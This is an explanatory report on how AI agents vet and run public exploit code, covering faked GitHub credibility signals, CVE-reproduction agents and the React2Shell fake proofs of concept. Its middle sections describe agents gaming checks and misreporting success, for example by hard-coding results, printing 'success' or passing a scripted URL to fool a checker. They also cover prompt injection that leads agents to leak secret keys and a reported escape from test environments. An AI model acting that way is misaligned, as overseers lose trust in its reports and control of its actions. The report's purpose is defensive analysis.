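Fake accounts can supply forks as easily as stars. About 7% of the accounts that He and colleagues linked to campaigns starred and forked heavily, and the researchers believe these came from sellers who offer both. *Weaponizing the Commons* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to fake other signs of credibility, including scheduled programs that make trivial edits so that an abandoned project seems active. It also describes how a repository's owner can list a well-known developer as co-author by putting that person's email address in the description of a change. GitHub doesn't notify the developer.

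| Sign | How an attacker fakes it | What it can still show |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | Buys them for as little as $0.10 each | Stars gained steadily from active accounts suggest real interest, though not safety |
| Forks | Uses the same throwaway accounts | An older fork may preserve a version to compare with the current one |
| Account age | Opens accounts and leaves them idle for months | A very new account is a reason for caution; an old one proves little |
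| Commit history | Automates trivial edits or copies another project's code | When a suspicious line appeared, and who added it |
| A researcher's name | Invents a person, or lists a real one as co-author | Authorship, if the researcher's own website or known account links to the repository |
| Polished README | Generates it with AI or copies it | Claims and installation steps that a reader can check |

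Even a genuine contributor may be weak evidence that a repository is trustworthy. In the Netskope case that Help Net Security reported, the attackers had invited a developer who had their own 568-star repository to collaborate before launch. The developer wrote real, working code, possibly in good faith. An assistant that correctly verified this person's identity and contributions would still have reached the wrong conclusion about the attackers' repository.

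A harmless repository can also become malicious later. He and colleagues found one that began as a machine-learning project and gained a link to malware six months later. An assistant that relies on a saved review, or on a description learned in training, may describe an outdated version.

Attackers also write READMEs to rank well in web searches. Trend Micro's *BoryptGrab Stealer Targets Users via Deceptive GitHub Pages* describes malicious repositories with READMEs full of search keywords. One repository, for a fake copy of a voice-changing program, ranked just below the legitimate result on Google. An assistant that reads the top few results would probably have received both pages.

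Software can catch some of these tricks. Cheng and colleagues built a detector that scored above 89% on every measure they used in a test on 392 labelled repositories and accounts. But they balanced the test set between abusive and honest examples, and abuse is much rarer on GitHub. If 2.5% of repositories were bad, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the good ones would be right in fewer than one in five of its warnings.

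### Ranking vulnerabilities by popularity

Star counts can still help show which flaws attract attention, though not which code is safe. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya, September 2026) proposes that defenders use such counts to decide what to patch first. Its GitHub Popularity Metric counts the GitHub users who have created, starred or forked any repository for a given CVE, with each user counted once. The main analysis includes only repositories that name a single CVE and that appeared after its number was reserved.

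The data cover 19,024 repositories for 7,978 CVEs, up to 11 February 2026. The researchers compared the scores with lists of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, and the best cut-off was a score of 12. Of the 2,012 CVEs that scored 12 or more, 873 (43%) were on the lists. Those 873 made up 62% of the exploited CVEs that had a repository in the data, but only 19% of all 4,610 CVEs on the lists. The F1 score, which combines the 43% and the 62%, is about 0.51. A high score is therefore a reason to look at a flaw sooner, but a low or missing score doesn't make it safe to ignore.

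The metric is most useful where official records lag. For 1,603 CVEs, an exploit repository was public at least a day before the CVE record. The researchers also noticed a high score of 166 for CVE-2024-21683, which the CVE Program had rejected. Leaked messages then showed a ransomware group discussing the vulnerability, and the programme restored the record in March 2025. An assistant that followed the usual advice to ignore rejected records would have dismissed the vulnerability.

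Akhoundali and colleagues call the metric predictive because interest in a flaw usually peaked before the US agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. The average flaw gained 176 interactions in the busiest 30 days before listing, compared with 14 in the busiest 30 days afterwards. GitHub users therefore often react before CISA does, but they may not react before attackers do, since news of an attack can send people to GitHub while CISA is still confirming it.

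The study doesn't test manipulation. The researchers acknowledge that someone could buy stars for unimportant CVEs to waste defenders' time, and suggest that counting each user once, raising the cut-off and stricter controls by GitHub would help. They also reviewed 200 repositories by hand and put the noise at 1%, but they counted repositories as valid even if they had suspicious code or no working code. The 1% figure shows that the repositories concern the CVEs they name, but it is very little evidence that the exploits work or that the interest is genuine.

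Counting each user once is a weak defence against bought stars, because sellers use many accounts. The smallest order He and colleagues list, at 2024 prices, was 20 stars for $2.40, enough to take a CVE from zero past the cut-off of 12. StarScout would not have flagged the purchase, since it excludes repositories with fewer than 50 suspected fake stars. An assistant that ranked patches by this metric alone could then move a harmless flaw up the list.

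The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a widely used score that estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, already takes popularity into account. Its fifth version includes a modified form of the metric that adds up stars, forks and watches without checking whether they come from different users, so one account can count many times. EPSS also uses hundreds of other variables, and Akhoundali and colleagues don't measure how much fake stars could change its scores. But an assistant that cites a high EPSS score and a popular exploit as two separate reasons for urgency may be counting some of the same stars twice.

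Peterson says that many commercial products also use GitHub PoCs as signs of risk without checking them. AI-written fakes generally attract few stars, so a star threshold would exclude many of them, but not those with bought stars.

Bought stars have become harder to check for. As Akhoundali and colleagues were finishing their paper, GitHub stopped letting users see which accounts had starred a repository. If that policy stays, an assistant will be able to see that a new exploit has 200 stars but not whether they came from week-old accounts.

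## Agents that download and run exploit code to confirm a vulnerability

Running an exploit against a copy of the vulnerable software tests it more directly than checking its stars, author name and README. Agents can now run such tests for a few dollars per vulnerability, but they have to read text written by strangers and often run strangers' code. They can also report a success that never happened.

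### From a CVE number to a verdict

*One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TAILOR, a system of cooperating agents that takes a CVE number and tries to reproduce the flaw by building a vulnerable copy of the software and attacking it. TAILOR extends CVE-GENIE, a system introduced in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025).

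TAILOR first gathers the CVE record, advisories, the patch and any available PoC. It condenses them into a profile that gives the affected version, the cause of the flaw, the steps that trigger it and the expected effect of a successful attack. TAILOR then uses one procedure for flaws that need a running web service and an older one, adapted from CVE-GENIE, for the rest.

An agent builds a web target by reading the project's documentation and installing the affected version in a Docker container, which separates a program and its files from the rest of the computer. A second agent checks that the right version is running. A third creates the accounts, logins and data the attack needs. For example, one user may have to create a document before another can read it without permission.

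The exploit agent then attacks the target, following the public PoC if the profile includes one. It reads the responses, revises its attack and tries again. When it classifies an attack as successful, it saves the exploit and its tools' output. A separate verifier compares that output with the expected effect and may also replay the attack.

TAILOR used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for most of this work and reproduced 112 of 200 CVEs (56%), with up to three attempts at each. The mean cost per CVE was $2.79 and the median was $1.34. CVE-GENIE had reproduced 428 of 841 (51%) at an average cost of $2.77, but TAILOR's collection was harder, since it included 79 CVEs that CVE-GENIE had failed to reproduce. TAILOR reproduced 34 of those. It failed on 88 CVEs overall, 52 of them while it was still building the target, so a report of "not reproduced" often means that the agent never tried the attack.

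Outside material enters at every step, and a bad source can do different damage at each.

| Step | Outside material | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Read the record | Description and affected versions | Make the agent test the wrong version or look for the wrong effect |
| Gather references | Advisories, READMEs and PoC repositories | Steer the agent with instructions in the text |
| Build the target | Packages, container images and setup guides | Run hostile code during installation |
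| Run the exploit | PoC scripts and their dependencies | Steal or change anything the agent can reach |
| Judge the result | Output from the exploit and the target | Imitate the signs of success |

These dangers follow from TAILOR's design, but He, Zhang and colleagues measured how often it reproduces genuine flaws and didn't test it with hostile sources. CVE-GENIE is exposed to the same dangers. It selects links from the CVE record by looking for words such as "security", "advisory" and "bounty", without checking who wrote the pages, then copies the pages and has an agent run any PoC it finds there. Links in a CVE record are probably safer than GitHub search results, since an attacker would first have to get a page into the record, but some records do link to unvetted exploits.

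An agent could avoid part of the risk by writing its own exploit instead of downloading one. TAILOR succeeded on 64.5% of CVEs for which the NVD linked to a PoC and 53.1% of those for which it didn't. Some of that gap may exist because people publish PoCs for easier flaws. Ullah and colleagues tested the effect more directly on 15 CVEs that CVE-GENIE could reliably reproduce. It still reproduced 11 after they removed the advisories and PoCs, and 9 when it had only the CVE description. An agent that writes its own exploit succeeds less often and spends more money, but it avoids running the code that is most likely to be malicious.

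### Instructions in the text an agent reads

An agent that writes its own exploit still has to read pages written by strangers. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested what hostile text could do to CAI, a framework for agents that carry out penetration tests. They put the text on a web server, asked CAI to examine the server with CAI's guardrails on, and checked the results by hand. The 14 variants they tried disguised a command in different ways, such as by encoding it or presenting it as evidence of a flaw.

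The researchers report that all 14 attacks worked. In the one they describe in most detail, the agent decoded a command that would have given the server's owner control of the agent's machine. Within 20 seconds of first contact, the agent was preparing to run the command, and the researchers stopped it. In another attack, the agent sent the server its environment variables (settings that programs on a computer can read), including a secret key for an online service. CAI had labeled the server's text as data to analyze, but the label didn't prevent the attacks.

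The researchers then added four layers of defence, which they say cut the attacks' success rate to zero with false alarms below 0.1%. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops CAI, so the developer was testing its own fix. An attacker who knew about the defences could write new variants, and blocking all the old ones is weak evidence of how well the defences would work against new ones.

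A penetration-testing agent may be unusually easy to mislead, because its job is to look for commands and flaws and then act on them. An exploit's README is also a good place to hide malicious commands, since readers expect to find commands there. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) describes a benchmark based on this idea. It consists of 500 genuine READMEs with hostile instructions inserted into the requirements or setup sections, where a user is likely to let an agent run commands without hesitation.

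Real attacks of this kind appear to be rare on GitHub. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched for text that GitHub hides from human readers but agents receive, such as HTML comments. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents in about 143 million issues, comments and pull requests (proposed changes to a project). The most common aim was to steal the agent's credentials. One attack was hidden in a bug report to Google's Gemini command-line tool and named the project's own agent and the tool it used to run commands. In the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories, they found two distinct attacks, each in two copies of a repository.

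Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline on five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and no attack succeeded once the researchers removed HTML comments. The 19% rate is far below CAI's 100%, but the two experiments differ greatly. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning wrote their attacks for one agent that already had permission to carry out attacks, while Nakibly and Babo replayed other people's attacks on agents that mostly sort bug reports or write code.

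Neither experiment had an agent reproduce a CVE from a hostile repository. The main README count is also skewed towards established projects, whereas a fake exploit for a flaw disclosed hours earlier may have no stars yet. Removing HTML comments before a model reads a page is easy and worth doing, but it won't stop an attacker who writes the malicious instruction openly as an installation step.

### Exploits that only print "success"

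An agent can also mislead its user without any attacker, by writing an exploit that doesn't work and reporting that it does. According to sechub.in's *Hacking using AI-written exploits*, manual review in a 2026 study found that 71.5% of supposedly successful exploits were invalid. Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) have since revised the study and renamed it *PoC-Gym*. Its main result is now 44%, based on an automatic check. An assistant that retrieves the sechub.in summary would repeat the older number and misdescribe the method.

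Gezgin and colleagues tested three models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and the smaller gpt-oss-20b) on 20 known flaws in Java software. Each model had the vulnerable program's source code and up to ten rounds of feedback. It had to write an exploit that attacked the program, checked for an effect such as a new file, and printed a marker if it found that effect. In most runs the researchers also gave the model a suspected path through the code, and the exploit had to reach the end of that path.

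Of 338 runs, 116 passed these tests. The researchers then reran the 116 exploits, recorded which lines of the program each one executed, and compared them with the location of the real flaw, which they knew from its patch. Only 65 exploits reached the vulnerable code, while the other 51, or 44% of the apparent successes, did not.

When agents were given a suspected path, 21 of 64 apparent successes were false (33%), compared with 30 of 52 (58%) without one. The guided runs succeeded less often overall, partly because some of the suggested paths led to the wrong code.

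The researchers read the 51 false exploits to find out what had gone wrong. Some contained their own imitation of the vulnerable code and attacked that. Others had the expected result hard-coded. One was supposed to create a file by injecting a command, but created it through the program's ordinary features. Another printed a success message whether or not its check had passed.

The true failure rate may be higher than 44%, because an exploit can reach the vulnerable lines with harmless input. Newer models may do better, as the researchers acknowledge, but AI-written exploits from 2025 are still online, and an assistant may retrieve one without knowing how its author tested it.

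An exploit that attacks its own imitation of the flaw will print "success" even against a patched server. An engineer who has just installed the correct update could conclude that the update failed. Running the exploit against a version known to be fixed would expose the problem, since a genuine exploit should not work there.

Other studies have found that agents overstate their success. *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a system that turns CVEs into security exercises. The system reported success on 499 of 554 CVEs, but 187 of those 499 failed when people checked them. In some cases the software was no longer available, so no system could have reproduced the flaw. In others, the test only searched the program's source code for certain text and never ran an attack.

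*Ulysses* (2026) measured how accurately agents judged their own exploits. A simple agent's claims of success were correct about 19% of the time, and those of a more elaborate agent that explored several hypotheses were correct about 42% of the time. The agents had started from the warnings of two automatic code scanners, and roughly half of those warnings were correct. An agent's claim to have confirmed a flaw was therefore apparently no better as evidence than the scanner's original warning.

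### Checks that don't rely on the agent's word

TAILOR uses a separate verifier to try to solve this problem. The verifier rejected five claimed successes in the 85 cases for which the researchers had both the agent's claim and the verifier's decision. Replaying the attacks was a stricter test and reproduced only 36 of 51 claimed effects. Some of the other 15 may have been genuine attacks that depended on a login or on data that had since changed. As He, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, reviewing saved evidence can't rule out fabrication, but TAILOR can accept a result on that review alone, without a successful replay.

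The details of the check matter a great deal, as Ullah and colleagues show with a flaw that makes the Python library sqlparse crash on deeply nested input. CVE-GENIE's first checking script accepted any run that ended in failure and displayed the name of the expected error, so an exploit could have passed by printing that name and quitting. After a reviewing agent objected, CVE-GENIE wrote a second script, which confirmed that the installed version was vulnerable, caught the error itself and checked that it came from sqlparse's own code. When the researchers removed the reviewing agents, correct reproductions in the 15-CVE test fell from 15 to 8.

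The better script reports success by printing a fixed phrase that is now public. An exploit could presumably pass the automatic part of the check by printing that phrase itself, although the reviewing agent might notice.

In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk at Black Hat 2025, Dolan-Gavitt argued that language models could not yet be trusted to validate their own findings. In one example, a misplaced quotation mark caused an agent to read the password file on its own machine, which it treated as the server's. His company, XBOW, takes a stricter approach, having the agent supply evidence and checking it with ordinary code that uses no AI.

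SQL injection is a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. To confirm it, the agent must supply two web requests, one meant to make the database wait one second and another meant to make it wait five. XBOW's code sends both requests itself and measures the difference in response time. A slow network might delay one reply, but it is unlikely to produce a gap of about four seconds, especially if the code repeats the test. Printing "success" does not help the agent, because the code measures only how long the server takes to answer.

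For other flaws, XBOW hides a long random string where an attacker shouldn't be able to read it, such as in a protected file or database. Unlike CVE-GENIE's fixed phrase, the string is practically impossible to guess, so an agent that returns it must have gained access.

Models still cheated on some of XBOW's checks. Cross-site scripting makes a website run an attacker's script in a visitor's browser. To test for it, XBOW's code opened an address supplied by the agent and waited for a particular pop-up. The code failed to require an ordinary web address, so the agent supplied an address that contained the script itself, and the pop-up appeared without any flaw in the website. Dolan-Gavitt also warns that a correct check can flag intended behavior as a vulnerability. Some home storage devices are designed to let their users read every file, so an agent can retrieve a hidden string from one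 without exploiting anything.

Ullah and colleagues found that when an agent couldn't install the real software, it sometimes built a simplified imitation. They also told their reviewing agent to watch for vulnerabilities that an agent had added on purpose. An imitation database that delays its response on command would pass XBOW's timing test, so the checker needs to confirm the product and version as well as the effect.

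Published success rates are hard to compare because systems count success differently. *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification* (Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino, 2025) reports reproducing 71 of 102 CVEs, using tests that the system itself generated. *PoCGen* (Simsek, Eghbali and Pradel, 2025) reports a similar rate, 395 of 560 flaws in JavaScript packages, but one of the researchers inspected every exploit by hand. *NICE* (2026) describes a system that costs $0.73 per CVE and has a separate evaluator. The researchers reviewed 12 of its successes and found no false ones, but with so small a sample, the true error rate could still be about one in five.

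Even a sound reproduction shows only that the flaw exists in the version the agent built, with the settings and accounts it chose, which is narrower than what the engineer asked. Suppose the agent read the altered Buildah record, which gives the fix as 1.24.0 instead of 1.25.0. It might build version 1.23, reproduce the flaw correctly, and leave the engineer believing that version 1.24 is safe.

### What isolation protects

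TAILOR attacks its targets inside containers on a local machine, which protects the rest of that machine from most accidents and much malware. But containers normally share the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw in that core can let a program escape. The agent may also find a way out. He, Zhang and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped their test environments and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A virtual machine with its own operating system is a stronger barrier than a container, especially if it has no route to the company's network.

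The exploit can still reach anything inside the barrier. In the CAI experiment, the secret key leaked because the agent's own commands could read the settings that contained it. The key would have leaked just as easily from a container with internet access. Likewise, an engineer who copies a customer database into the target to make the test realistic also exposes it to the exploit. TAILOR used invented or locally generated data instead.

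Cutting off internet access would stop most theft, but an agent usually needs a connection to download packages and build the target. It could disconnect after the build, before running the exploit. A package could still steal something during installation, so credentials should stay out of the container from the start.

TAILOR's replay stage rejects exploits that contain unsafe shell commands, and it withheld three for this reason. But by then the exploit agent has usually run the attack at least once. A test run that shows nothing malicious doesn't prove the code is safe, since ChocoPoC did nothing unless it found the exploit script under its expected name.

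Malware can also escape the container in the saved results. When an exploit succeeds, TAILOR saves it and as much of the environment as possible so that other people can repeat the test. If a package had planted files in the container's Python installation, as ChocoPoC did, those files could be saved too and run again on a colleague's machine. Rebuilding the environment from known packages is safer than sharing a copy that has run untrusted code.

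An exploit in a sealed container can still print a false "success", and faking a result may be easier if the checker runs in the same container. CVE-GENIE's improved script for sqlparse loads the exploit into its own process, where hostile code could alter the check. XBOW's timing test avoids this because the code that sends the requests and measures the delay can run on a different machine from the exploit.

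## React2Shell and the exploits that did not work

A failed exploit can mislead a defender as badly as a faked success. In December 2025, companies hurried to test their websites for the React2Shell flaw (CVE-2025-55182), but for about a day nearly all the exploits they could find online could not work against a real site. An engineer or AI agent trying one of these would have seen it fail whether or not the site was vulnerable.

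React is a popular library for building web pages, and React Server Components let parts of a page run on the server. The browser sends data to the server in numbered pieces that refer to one another, and the server reassembles them. According to Trend Micro's *CVE-2025-55182*, React failed to check whether a property named in those pieces belonged to the browser's data or was inherited by every JavaScript object. An attacker could name inherited properties to reach the function that turns text into running code. The attack took a single web request and no login. It happened before React checked which of the site's functions the request called, so a server was at risk whatever functions its developer had made available.

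### From disclosure to a working exploit

Davidson (2025) writes in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* that he reported the flaw to Meta, the company behind React, on 29 November. React's developers and Vercel, which makes the Next.js web framework, announced it and released patches on 3 December. Within hours, a GitHub user called ejpir posted what looked like an exploit. Datadog's *CVE-2025-55182 (React2Shell)* (2025) lists it as the first proof of concept and as non-functional. Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) did not confirm a working exploit until the following afternoon, US time.

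| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 December | React and Vercel disclose the flaw and release patches |
| 3 December, about 22:00 | Datadog sees the first scans for it |
| 4 December, 03:25 | Davidson warns that many supposed PoCs are not genuine |
| 4 December, 21:30 | Rapid7 has confirmed a working exploit by a researcher called maple3142 |
| 5 December, morning | Davidson publishes his own exploits |
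| 5 December, 15:00 | CISA lists the flaw as exploited |

Sources disagree about who published the first working exploit and when, which could mislead an assistant. Datadog credits the engineer Moritz Sanft. Baines (2025), in *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub*, credits maple3142, although VulnCheck's own database dates Sanft's repository to almost ten hours before Rapid7's confirmation. Sanft may have opened the repository before he had a working exploit. Davidson says that a real exploit began to circulate about 30 hours after disclosure, which fits the time of Rapid7's confirmation better.

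Trend Micro's timeline puts the CISA listing on 6 December. Rapid7 gives 5 December, as do SC Media's *React2Shell lands on CISA’s KEV list* (2025) and the copy of CISA's own entry in GCVE, a vulnerability database.

Rapid7's page has a notice that a working exploit exists, but further down it still has a paragraph from 4 December with the statement that there is no known public exploit code. Retrieval software often splits a long page into passages and gives the model only the one that best matches the query. If the model receives only the old paragraph, an engineer could get the answer, months later, that nobody has published an exploit.

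### Demonstrations on servers built to fail

Ejpir's exploit asked the server to run a function from "vm", a component that executes text as code. Davidson warned that an exploit of this kind isn't a valid PoC if it works only when the developer has deliberately let browsers call a dangerous function. Letting strangers run code or write files would be dangerous on any server, even a patched one. Next.js also compiles the list of functions that browsers may call, and that list doesn't include these dangerous functions.

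The security company Miggo ran such exploits against its own Next.js applications, and they failed. They worked on the example servers that came with them because whoever wrote those servers had built in the weakness. Each example server loaded one of React's internal files, gave it an invented list of permitted functions that included vm, and then called whatever function the request named. In a real application, Next.js identifies each permitted function by a hash computed from a random value, the file's location and the function's name, so a request for plain "vm" would not match any of them.

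Testing the demonstration on patched software would also have exposed the problem. The patch stops React from following properties that an object inherits, but vm's code-running functions are its own properties, so Miggo concludes that the patch would not have prevented such an attack. The demonstration should therefore also succeed on a patched copy of React, like the AI-written exploits that attacked their own imitation of a flaw.

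The first false exploit was largely the work of a language model. *Reacting to Shells* (Black, 2025) reports that ejpir's repository now carries a notice that Claude drove the research. During the first hours it had no such notice, and its description called the code the "real working POC". An assistant that retrieved the repository on 3 December would therefore have read that claim without the disclaimer it would find today.

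Black says many reputable organisations accepted the exploit as genuine. The real flaw was hard to see because React's patch was about 700 lines long and mixed the fix with unrelated changes. Miggo thinks the developers did this deliberately to slow attackers down, and admits that its own researchers spent time on a part of the patch that didn't lead them to the flaw. But VulnCheck's researchers quickly noticed that the exploit didn't match the fix. An assistant could have made the same comparison, though Miggo says language models also misread the patch. Neither company reports testing whether an assistant would recommend the repository to a defender.

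Attackers used the false exploit too. Datadog's records of scanning traffic show ejpir's payload first, then Sanft's once it was public, and then Davidson's. Infosecurity Magazine's *React2Shell Under Active Exploitation by China-Nexus Hackers* reports an explanation from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, that attackers would rather try any available tool quickly than test it first. Attackers' use of an exploit is therefore poor evidence that it works. A log full of failed attempts from 4 December also doesn't show that a server withstood React2Shell, because many of those requests would have failed on any server. AWS adds that the noise from failed attempts can hide more capable attacks.

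### What a failed exploit says about a server

Davidson worried that the invalid PoCs would lead people to conclude that vulnerable services were safe. An assistant would make this mistake if it ran an exploit, saw it fail and reported "the exploit failed, so we are safe". How wrong that is depends on two numbers. Let v be the probability, before the test, that the system is vulnerable, and let q be the chance that the exploit works on a system that is vulnerable. If the exploit never succeeds against a safe system, then after a failure

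P(vulnerable | failure) = v(1 − q) / (v(1 − q) + 1 − v).

Suppose a company has 1,000 servers and half are vulnerable, so v is 0.5. An exploit with a q of 0.95 will fail on 25 of the 500 vulnerable servers and on all 500 safe ones, so about 5% of the servers that "pass" are vulnerable. With a q of 0.28, the exploit fails on 360 vulnerable servers and 500 safe ones, and the share rises to about 42%. An exploit like ejpir's has a q of zero for any ordinary Next.js site, so the share is 50%, the same as before the test.

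| Chance that the exploit works on a vulnerable system | Still vulnerable after a failure, if v was 50% | Still vulnerable after a failure, if v was 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 31% |
| 28% | 42% | 87% |
| 0% | 50% | 90% |

The last column better fits an engineer who already knows the server runs an affected version. In that case, even if a very good exploit fails, there is still a 31% chance that the server is vulnerable, which is far too high to justify cancelling an upgrade.

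Running more exploits helps only if they are different. Three failures with unrelated exploits, each with a q of 0.28, would lower a 50% estimate to about 27%. Three failures with copies of one exploit would lower it only to 42%, the same as one failure. Miggo counted about a dozen copycats of the early false exploit, so an agent that reports "I tried twelve public exploits and none worked" may have run the same test twelve times.

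It is better to estimate q, the chance that the exploit works on a vulnerable server, before relying on it. Datadog showed that a blank application created with the standard setup tool for Next.js 16.0.6 was vulnerable. An agent could build that application in a few minutes and test the exploit on it first. If the exploit fails there, its failure on the company's server is no evidence that the server is safe. If it succeeds, q is probably high for an unprotected server, though a firewall could still block that particular exploit while the company's server remained vulnerable.

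Scanners can also flag sites that are not exploitable. In a 4 December note, Davidson praised scanners such as the security company Assetnote's for finding unpatched Next.js sites. However, some hosting providers had added protections inside the running application, so a site on a vulnerable version might not be exploitable. Researchers were sending companies reports based on scanner results, and he thought many of these reports could be false alarms. He had no method to share for confirming whether a given site was exploitable, and advised anyone in doubt to patch.

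Not every source gives the right version numbers for patching. Rapid7 and Datadog agree that the affected React packages are versions 19.0, 19.1.0, 19.1.1 and 19.2.0, with fixes in 19.0.1, 19.1.2 and 19.2.1. Trend Micro lists 19.0.0 as affected but also gives "19.0.0 or later" as the fix, and repeats this in its list of immediate actions. It also gives 15.1.3 as a fixed version of Next.js, while Datadog gives 15.1.9. An engineer who followed Trend Micro's advice could install a vulnerable version and believe it was patched. NCSC Ireland (2025), the Irish government's cyber security centre, makes a safer mistake. Its table lists every version from 19.0.0 to 19.2.0 as affected, including two of the fixed ones, although the description below it names the four affected versions correctly.

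An assistant could also miss the flaw by looking for the wrong product. Next.js contains its own copy of React, and many tools that list a program's dependencies don't report that copy. Vercel therefore published a second CVE number, CVE-2025-66478, which was later rejected as a duplicate. Davidson calls the rejection "technically correct". An assistant that ignored the rejected record without following it to the first one could miss the evidence that Next.js sites were affected.

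### How often published exploits work

The figure of 0.28 comes from *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025), the most thorough attempt so far to measure how usable PoCs are. Dang, Li and colleagues collected 470,921 PoC reports from 13 databases, including Exploit-DB, Metasploit and GitHub. Each report contains instructions for using the PoC, along with the code if there is any. Only 21.1% of the 234,982 CVEs published by July 2024 had a PoC report.

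The researchers then picked 150 CVEs at random from those with reports and had ten postdoctoral researchers and graduate students try to reproduce them (the paper's abstract gives the number of participants as eight). All had more than three years' experience in security. They worked in two groups of five, and each group attempted all 150. At first, participants could use only what was in the reports. If that failed, they could use their own knowledge and any tools they liked. When the groups' results differed, they discussed the case and tried again until they agreed.

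The reports alone were enough to reproduce 42 of the 150 vulnerabilities (28%). Another 76 took extra work, for a total of 118 (79%). Scripts worked much more often than written steps. By the paper's counts, 34 of the 83 vulnerabilities with a script could be reproduced directly (41%, though the paper prints 51%), compared with 8 of the 67 that required a person to follow steps by hand.

Dang and colleagues attribute 47 of the initial failures to incomplete reports, 16 to trouble setting up the software, 4 to errors when the PoC ran, 2 to unexpected output and 2 to unknown causes. These categories cover 71 of the 108 initial failures, and the paper doesn't account for the other 37. Of the 32 vulnerabilities that nobody could reproduce, they attribute 22 to setup problems, often because the software was closed-source or the vulnerable version was no longer available. They attribute eight to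 incomplete reports and two to unknown causes.

The 0.28 figure only illustrates the calculation. q is the chance that an exploit works on an existing vulnerable system, but the participants had to build that system first, so some of their failures are not evidence about the exploit. The 28% also describes vulnerabilities rather than single exploits, since 63 of the 150 had more than one report. The sample runs from 2003 to 2024 and comes mostly from established databases, which are very different from GitHub on the first day after a disclosure. On that first day, q for React2Shell was close to zero. Two days later, it was probably very high for someone who chose Davidson's exploit. A defender who does as much work as the participants did might use 79% instead. If the chance that a system is vulnerable starts at 50%, a failed exploit would then lower it to 18%.

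Dang and colleagues used software to check the reports for the parts that a complete report should have. They found steps for triggering the flaw in 58% of the reports, but a description of what success looks like in only 0.8%. Without that description, an agent can mistake a working attack for a failure. For instance, it may expect a visible message when the exploit instead creates a file.

The study also includes direct evidence about language models. Of the 76 vulnerabilities that took extra work, the participants solved 49 with the help of a model, mostly a version of GPT-4o. In 37 cases the model filled in missing details, such as a suitable operating system. In nine it diagnosed an error, and in three it rewrote an outdated exploit for modern software. The participants solved the other 27 by combining several reports. The study had no comparison group working without a model, so it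 can't show how many of the 49 the participants would have solved anyway. They also knew that every flaw in the sample was supposed to be real, and could keep correcting the model's guesses until something worked. A defender testing a server that may be safe doesn't know whether to keep trying after an exploit fails.

The best-known count of public React2Shell exploits is about 145. It comes from Trend Micro, which writes "nearly 145" in one place and "approximately 145" in another, and doesn't explain how it found or counted the exploits. Trend Micro adds that most of them do not trigger the flaw. A summary that left this out would mislead readers into thinking that attackers had about 145 working exploits.

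VulnCheck reached a larger total and a better success rate. Baines reports that by noon on 10 December the company had approved 128 GitHub exploits for React2Shell and blocked 127. The criteria probably account for some of the difference, since VulnCheck approved many variations on the same few exploits and at least one tool that tests for the flaw without running any code. Baines describes the first wave as almost entirely useless AI output, so the roughly even split by 10 December does not show how sharply the mix changed on the afternoon of 4 December.

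The ratio was normal for GitHub, though he calls it "brutal". Peterson writes that VulnCheck had accepted around 51% of GitHub exploits over the previous couple of years, and about 45% in the first seven and a half months of 2026. The most common reason for rejection was that the repository contained no exploit, only a placeholder, a summary or a script that checks for the flaw, and the second most common was that the code was fake and written by AI.

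VulnCheck sells curated exploit data, so it benefits if customers believe that public code needs sorting. Its rejection rate also doesn't measure how much code fails, because the company rejects copies of other people's repositories, some of which presumably work, and scripts that only check for a flaw, which may be what a defender needs. The fall from 51% to 45% could partly reflect stricter reviewing, although Peterson attributes it to AI-generated material and doesn't mention any change in the rules.

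An assistant that had read the published research on CVE-2026-55200, a memory flaw in the libssh2 library, could have rejected Peterson's example of a fake exploit without running it. The repository's README padded out the official description of the flaw without adding anything. The code waited for the victim's machine to connect back, as if the attack had succeeded, but had none of the preparation that such an attack on memory would need. It also sent its data unencrypted, although the research shows that an attacker can reach the flaw only through one particular encryption method. Peterson considers this about as convincing as AI fakes get.

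### Why blocking one exploit leaves the risk in place

An assistant might also wrongly conclude that blocking this exploit removes the risk. Many companies protect their sites with a web application firewall, which inspects incoming requests and rejects those that match a rule. An assistant that had read only ejpir's repository might suggest a rule against requests that mention vm's code-running function. The rule would block harmless requests and let every real attack through. Black reports that some security firms did base detection rules on the false exploit.

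Testing a firewall rule based on a fake exploit would give engineers false confidence. The engineer sends the exploit, the firewall rejects it, and the log records a blocked attack. The exploit would have failed without the firewall too, but nobody would know that without trying it on an unprotected, vulnerable copy of the software.

Rules based on a real exploit can be too narrow as well. Datadog classifies React2Shell as prototype pollution, in which an attacker alters the template from which JavaScript objects inherit. Several working exploits contain the telltale word `__proto__`. Trend Micro calls this classification a misconception because the shortest working exploit doesn't use the word. A firewall that looks for the word would therefore miss the attack. An assistant's advice could depend on which company's page it retrieved.

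Attackers can also rewrite an exploit without changing what it does. The simplest early exploits ran an operating-system command, and many early detection rules matched the code that runs one. VulnCheck's team got past a large share of those rules with a version that stayed inside the running JavaScript program. Black also describes writing parts of the request as numeric character codes, which React decodes but a simple text match does not. This encoding would get past some of the patterns Trend Micro recommends blocking, unless the firewall decodes the request first.

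Firewalls were still useful. Davidson says that Meta and Vercel coordinated with firewall and hosting providers before the announcement, so some sites were protected from the moment the CVE became public. Those providers had information from people who knew the real flaw. An assistant working from public pages on 3 December did not have that information, and its safest recommendation would have been to upgrade.

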